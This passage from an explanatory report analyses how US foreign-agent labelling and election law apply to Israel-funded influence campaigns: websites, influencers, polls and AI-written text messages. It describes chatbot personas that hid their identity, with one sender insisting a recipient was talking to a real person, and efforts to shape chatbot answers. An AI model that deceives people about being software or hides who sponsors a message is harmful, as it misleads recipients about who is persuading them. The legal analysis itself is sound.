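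The standard statement begins "This material is distributed by", names the agent and the foreign principal, and refers readers to the Justice Department for more information. Starboard's label could follow this wording exactly and still be uninformative, because the registration reportedly gives LDRS as the foreign principal, and few Americans would connect "on behalf of LDRS Group" with Israel. Clock Tower X also works through an intermediary, but its labels name the State of Israel. Starboard's label would be more useful to readers if it named both LDRS and Israel.

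The guidance treats some kinds of content in detail and leaves out others that Starboard may use.

| Content | Label | Copy for the Justice Department |
|---|---|---|
| Web article or email | In the text | Uploaded within 48 hours |
| Social-media post | Required, but the guidance gives no position | Uploaded as a PDF |
| Online video | At the start, and on screen long enough to read | Sent monthly on a disc or drive |
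| Audio broadcast | Read aloud at the start | Sent monthly on a disc or drive |
| Text message | No specific instructions | No specific instructions |
| Poll | No specific instructions | No specific instructions |

Polls are the hardest material to classify under the labelling rules. A neutral question, such as whether someone has a favourable view of Israel, gives the respondent no information, so Starboard could argue that it needs no label. A question that begins with an argument for Israel is harder to distinguish from the campaign's other content. Starboard has a practical reason to want polls exempt, because a label naming Israel could affect people's answers.

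Starboard could ask the Justice Department for an advisory opinion, which costs $96. The department aims to reply within 30 days, a quarter of the pilot's length. It publishes these opinions without the parties' names, so outsiders might not know that Starboard had asked.

Published accounts of Starboard's registration mention no copies of its content, which isn't surprising because the accounts appeared within weeks of the filing. Once Starboard starts sending content, copies of articles and emails should reach the department within days. Econora's *Israel* (2026), one of Clock Tower X's articles, is dated 10 August and reached the department the next afternoon. Videos could take a month, so the public record may lag behind a campaign that relies on them.

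### Text messages without a label

The labelling rule is a more immediate problem for the "Friends for Peace" texts, because many recipients had to find out for themselves who was behind the messages. The rule applies to an agent that "causes" material "to be transmitted" as well as to one that sends it directly, so Clock Tower X can't avoid it by paying SparkFire to send the texts.

The law requires the label "in" the material, and a label on a linked page does not obviously satisfy that. Clock Tower X could argue that the opening message only asks for an opinion, and that the label appears on the page where the information is. That defence is reasonable for a text that contains only a question and a link, but much weaker for the later messages, in which the sender argues with the recipient. When "John" warned Jessica in Alabama about fake accounts posing as civilians in Gaza, the information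 was in the text itself.

The label's length is a poor reason to leave it out of a text message. With Clock Tower X's and Israel's names filled in, the standard label has 165 characters, five more than fit in a single standard text. But phones routinely join the parts of longer messages, and the campaign could put the label in the first message.

The duty to file copies is less clear. It covers printed matter, and any other material that the agent intends or expects to reach at least two people or that is suited to such distribution. That includes a stock argument sent to thousands of phones, but it might not include a reply that a language model writes for one person. The labelling rule has no such exception, so a firm could have to label an AI's replies without having to file them, and the public would then never see most of what the AI wrote.

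### Rules on AI-written messages

The Justice Department's guidance, last updated in July 2026, does not mention AI or chatbots. The act's duties do not depend on who or what wrote a message, so a foreign agent must label AI-written material like any other. But the standard label identifies only the sponsor, so a text from "Emma" could be fully labelled without disclosing that "Emma" is software.

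The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts automated texts sent without consent. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, however, its limits on autodialling have mainly applied to equipment that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence, so a campaign that texts people from a list usually falls outside them. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the act, so callers generally need consent to use them. The ruling does not cover written texts.

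California bans using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity, but only if the bot is meant to sell something or influence a vote, and only on public websites and apps. Texts about foreign policy, such as those from the sender who tried to persuade Beth Surdut that she was talking to a real person, probably meet neither condition. Many states also regulate AI-made images or recordings of election candidates, but recipients of these texts have not described any.

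### Influencers who have not registered

The dispute over influencers began in the autumn of 2025 with the Esther Project, a campaign that Bridges Partners runs for Israel through Havas. Responsible Statecraft's *Who are the 'influencers' Israel is paying $7k per post?* reported that the campaign planned to use 14 to 18 influencers, who were due to start posting in July. The only person registered was Uri Steinberg, one of the two owners of Bridges Partners. The publication searched X, TikTok and Instagram for the standard label with the firm's name and found no immediate results.

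Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute thinks the law is straightforward and that anyone a foreign government pays to influence Americans on its behalf should register. A lawyer who specialises in the act told Responsible Statecraft that a short form might be enough. Experts also told the publication that influencers must put a disclaimer in each post or on their profile. A disclaimer in the post is more useful, because people who see a video in their feed may never open the profile.

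The Quincy Institute and Public Citizen took the matter to the Justice Department in November 2025. In July 2026, the Quincy Institute was still reporting that paid influencers had not disclosed their financial relationships with Israel.

Bridges described its work as promoting "cultural interchange" between the two countries, according to The Forward. This resembles the exemption for academic and artistic work, which doesn't cover political campaigns. Publicity work for a foreign client can require registration even when it isn't political. The description would therefore not exempt an influencer paid to promote Israel.

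Individuals are harder to judge while their names and posts are unknown. Some may not have started work, and others may have signed with an American agency without learning who the client was. In 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly funding American influencers through a Tennessee company. The influencers said they had not known where the money came from. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, so someone who was deceived has a good defence. That defence is weaker for participants in the Esther Project, because anyone who knew they were working for Bridges could have found its client in the public database.

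A guest who accepts a free trip to Israel without promising to publish anything may not be an agent under the act. That could change if the host asks for particular posts, because a request can be enough to make the guest an agent.

Registering performers is clearly practical, since Havtam Layo, one of the debaters in Bimot's much smaller project, did it.

### Labels that chatbots leave out

Clock Tower X has a better record of labelling its websites. The Washington Examiner found a statement naming the firm and the State of Israel on all 11 sites it reviewed. The firm also files copies of its material with the Justice Department. It published *Iran's War Against the West Is No Longer in the Shadows* (2026) on its Justorium site on 11 June, and the Justice Department received a copy with the label two days later.

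A chatbot can still use the page without showing the label. Software that extracts an article's text often discards the top and bottom of the page, and a chatbot may leave out the label even if it receives it. In Drop Site's test, Perplexity and Copilot both omitted Paxpoint's connection to Israel.

This probably doesn't put Clock Tower X in breach. Its duty is to label the material it transmits, and it did. The chatbot's developer has no duty under the act, because it is not working at Israel's request. A court would have to read the act very broadly to find that Clock Tower X "causes" the chatbot's answer "to be transmitted". The firm's contract to influence such answers supports that reading, but the chatbot generates its own wording from several sources, and the firm neither sees nor controls the result.

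Clock Tower X could reduce the problem by naming Israel in the first sentence of every article, where extraction software is likely to keep it. The law does not clearly require this, because it calls for a "conspicuous" statement and lets the attorney general define "conspicuous".

It is less clear that the Hanover Institute's small notice at the bottom of its site complies with the law, because even human readers could miss it. The site originally claimed to have no external funding, which suggests that the notice may have been missing at first. If so, Piro failed to label its first reports properly, even if it sent copies to the Justice Department.

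### Do layers of contractors hide the sponsor?

Critics argue that Israel's chains of contractors defeat the purpose of disclosure. The Daily Caller did business with Israel's contractors without knowing who the client was, and feralamerica found that the data company Refinition did too. The Intercept could name many of Clock Tower X's subcontractors only after the firm filed an account of its spending, months after the first payments.

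Israeli officials have also considered a suggestion from legal advisers to avoid registration by sending money through an American nonprofit, according to NYPAN's *Israel feared legal trouble over US advocacy efforts, leaked files suggest* (2024). Liat Glazer, then a legal adviser to the strategic affairs ministry, wrote that the ministry would still have "means of supervision and management", including through grants and "oral meetings and updates". The plan was legally risky because a group that takes direction from a foreign government can be its agent even if the instructions are unwritten.

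The contractors' best reply is that they have made the disclosure the law requires by registering. The act permits intermediaries, and filings often name the whole chain, as Targeted Communications' *Supplemental Statement* does. Starboard's filing likewise connects LDRS to the State of Israel, so the arrangement is quite different from the secret one Glazer described.

This is a good answer to the charge that Starboard is hiding its sponsor from the government or the press. But most people who receive a message will never search the database, so only the label can tell them who is behind it. A registered firm that leaves out the label therefore omits the part of the disclosure its audience is most likely to see.

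### Foreign money and elections

Federal law bars foreign nationals, including foreign governments and companies, from contributing to federal, state and local elections or paying for messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate. The ban also applies to indirect spending, so Israel could not avoid it by sending the money through LDRS and Starboard.

In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court in Washington read the ban as leaving foreign nationals free to speak about issues, as long as they do not expressly support or oppose a candidate. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2012. A video arguing that the United States should keep arming Israel would therefore normally be legal, even the day before an election.

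Naming a candidate adds legal risk. Foreign nationals can't pay for broadcast, cable or satellite ads that name a federal candidate and reach that candidate's voters within 60 days of a general election. The rule doesn't cover email, texts or most online video. Starboard signed its contract within the 60-day period, but the reported terms name no candidate.

The published "Friends for Peace" texts also look like messages about policy issues. A question about peace talks with Iran, for example, is not a call to vote for or against a candidate.

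The ban covers contributions of any "thing of value", not just money, so the results of these campaigns could also fall under it. If Starboard used Israel's money to find out which conservatives were persuadable and then gave that information free to an American campaign, the gift could be an illegal foreign contribution. The same applies to SparkFire's conversation logs, since SparkFire also works for American political committees. There is no evidence that either firm has shared such data. A firm can legally work for both a foreign government and American political clients if it keeps their money and data separate.

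### How strictly does the government enforce the act?

A wilful violation of the act can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Some lesser offences carry up to six months and $5,000. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a firm to register or correct its filings. The Justice Department often starts by requesting information in a letter.

Prosecution became less likely in February 2025. On her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", which is very different from a registered marketing firm leaving out a label. Ervin (2025), in *Update on the Proposed Amendments to the Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations*, described this policy as much narrower than the previous administration's approach.

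Most public enforcement in 2025 continued older investigations and prosecutions, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). The law firm also describes a presidential memorandum that directs investigators to consider FARA charges against organisations and people suspected of supporting "domestic terrorism". The government therefore still wants to use the law, but its stated targets have little in common with Israel's contractors.

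The department's tone changed after Todd Blanche became attorney general in August 2026. On 16 September it issued a press release warning of criminal and civil penalties for failing to disclose work for foreign interests. It objected to foreign governments' use of "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding" to influence public debate illegally. In *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, a podcast by the legal site Just Security, Aaron and Hickey (2026) treated the announcement as unusual. The law firm Wiley wrote in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* that it might signal more enforcement.

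"False affiliations" would fairly describe "Friends for Peace" if no such organisation exists. But the release also refers to sedition and interference with official proceedings, which suggests that the department had other targets in mind. The release cites a second law, which requires agents of foreign governments to notify the attorney general. Registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act counts as notice, so Starboard is at less risk under that law than an unregistered influencer is.

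The department keeps its investigations confidential and does not tell people what happened to the information they sent. It could therefore be looking into the complaints about Israel's contractors even though no case has been announced.

Clearer rules may come before stricter enforcement. In January 2025 the Justice Department published *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations*, a proposal to revise regulations it had last amended in 2007. The department kept the proposal when it dropped dozens of other planned rules, according to the law firm Covington's *DOJ Withdraws Dozens of Regulatory Actions Keeps FARA NPRM* (2025).

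In August 2026 the department announced that it was considering a final rule with many but not all of the proposed changes. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the rule should clarify how to label digital media and widen some exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use. The labeling change could settle where a label belongs in a social-media post, and perhaps in a text message. FARA.us' *Final Rules (Finally)?* (2026) says that the department has not announced when it will decide, so Starboard may well finish its pilot under the existing rules.
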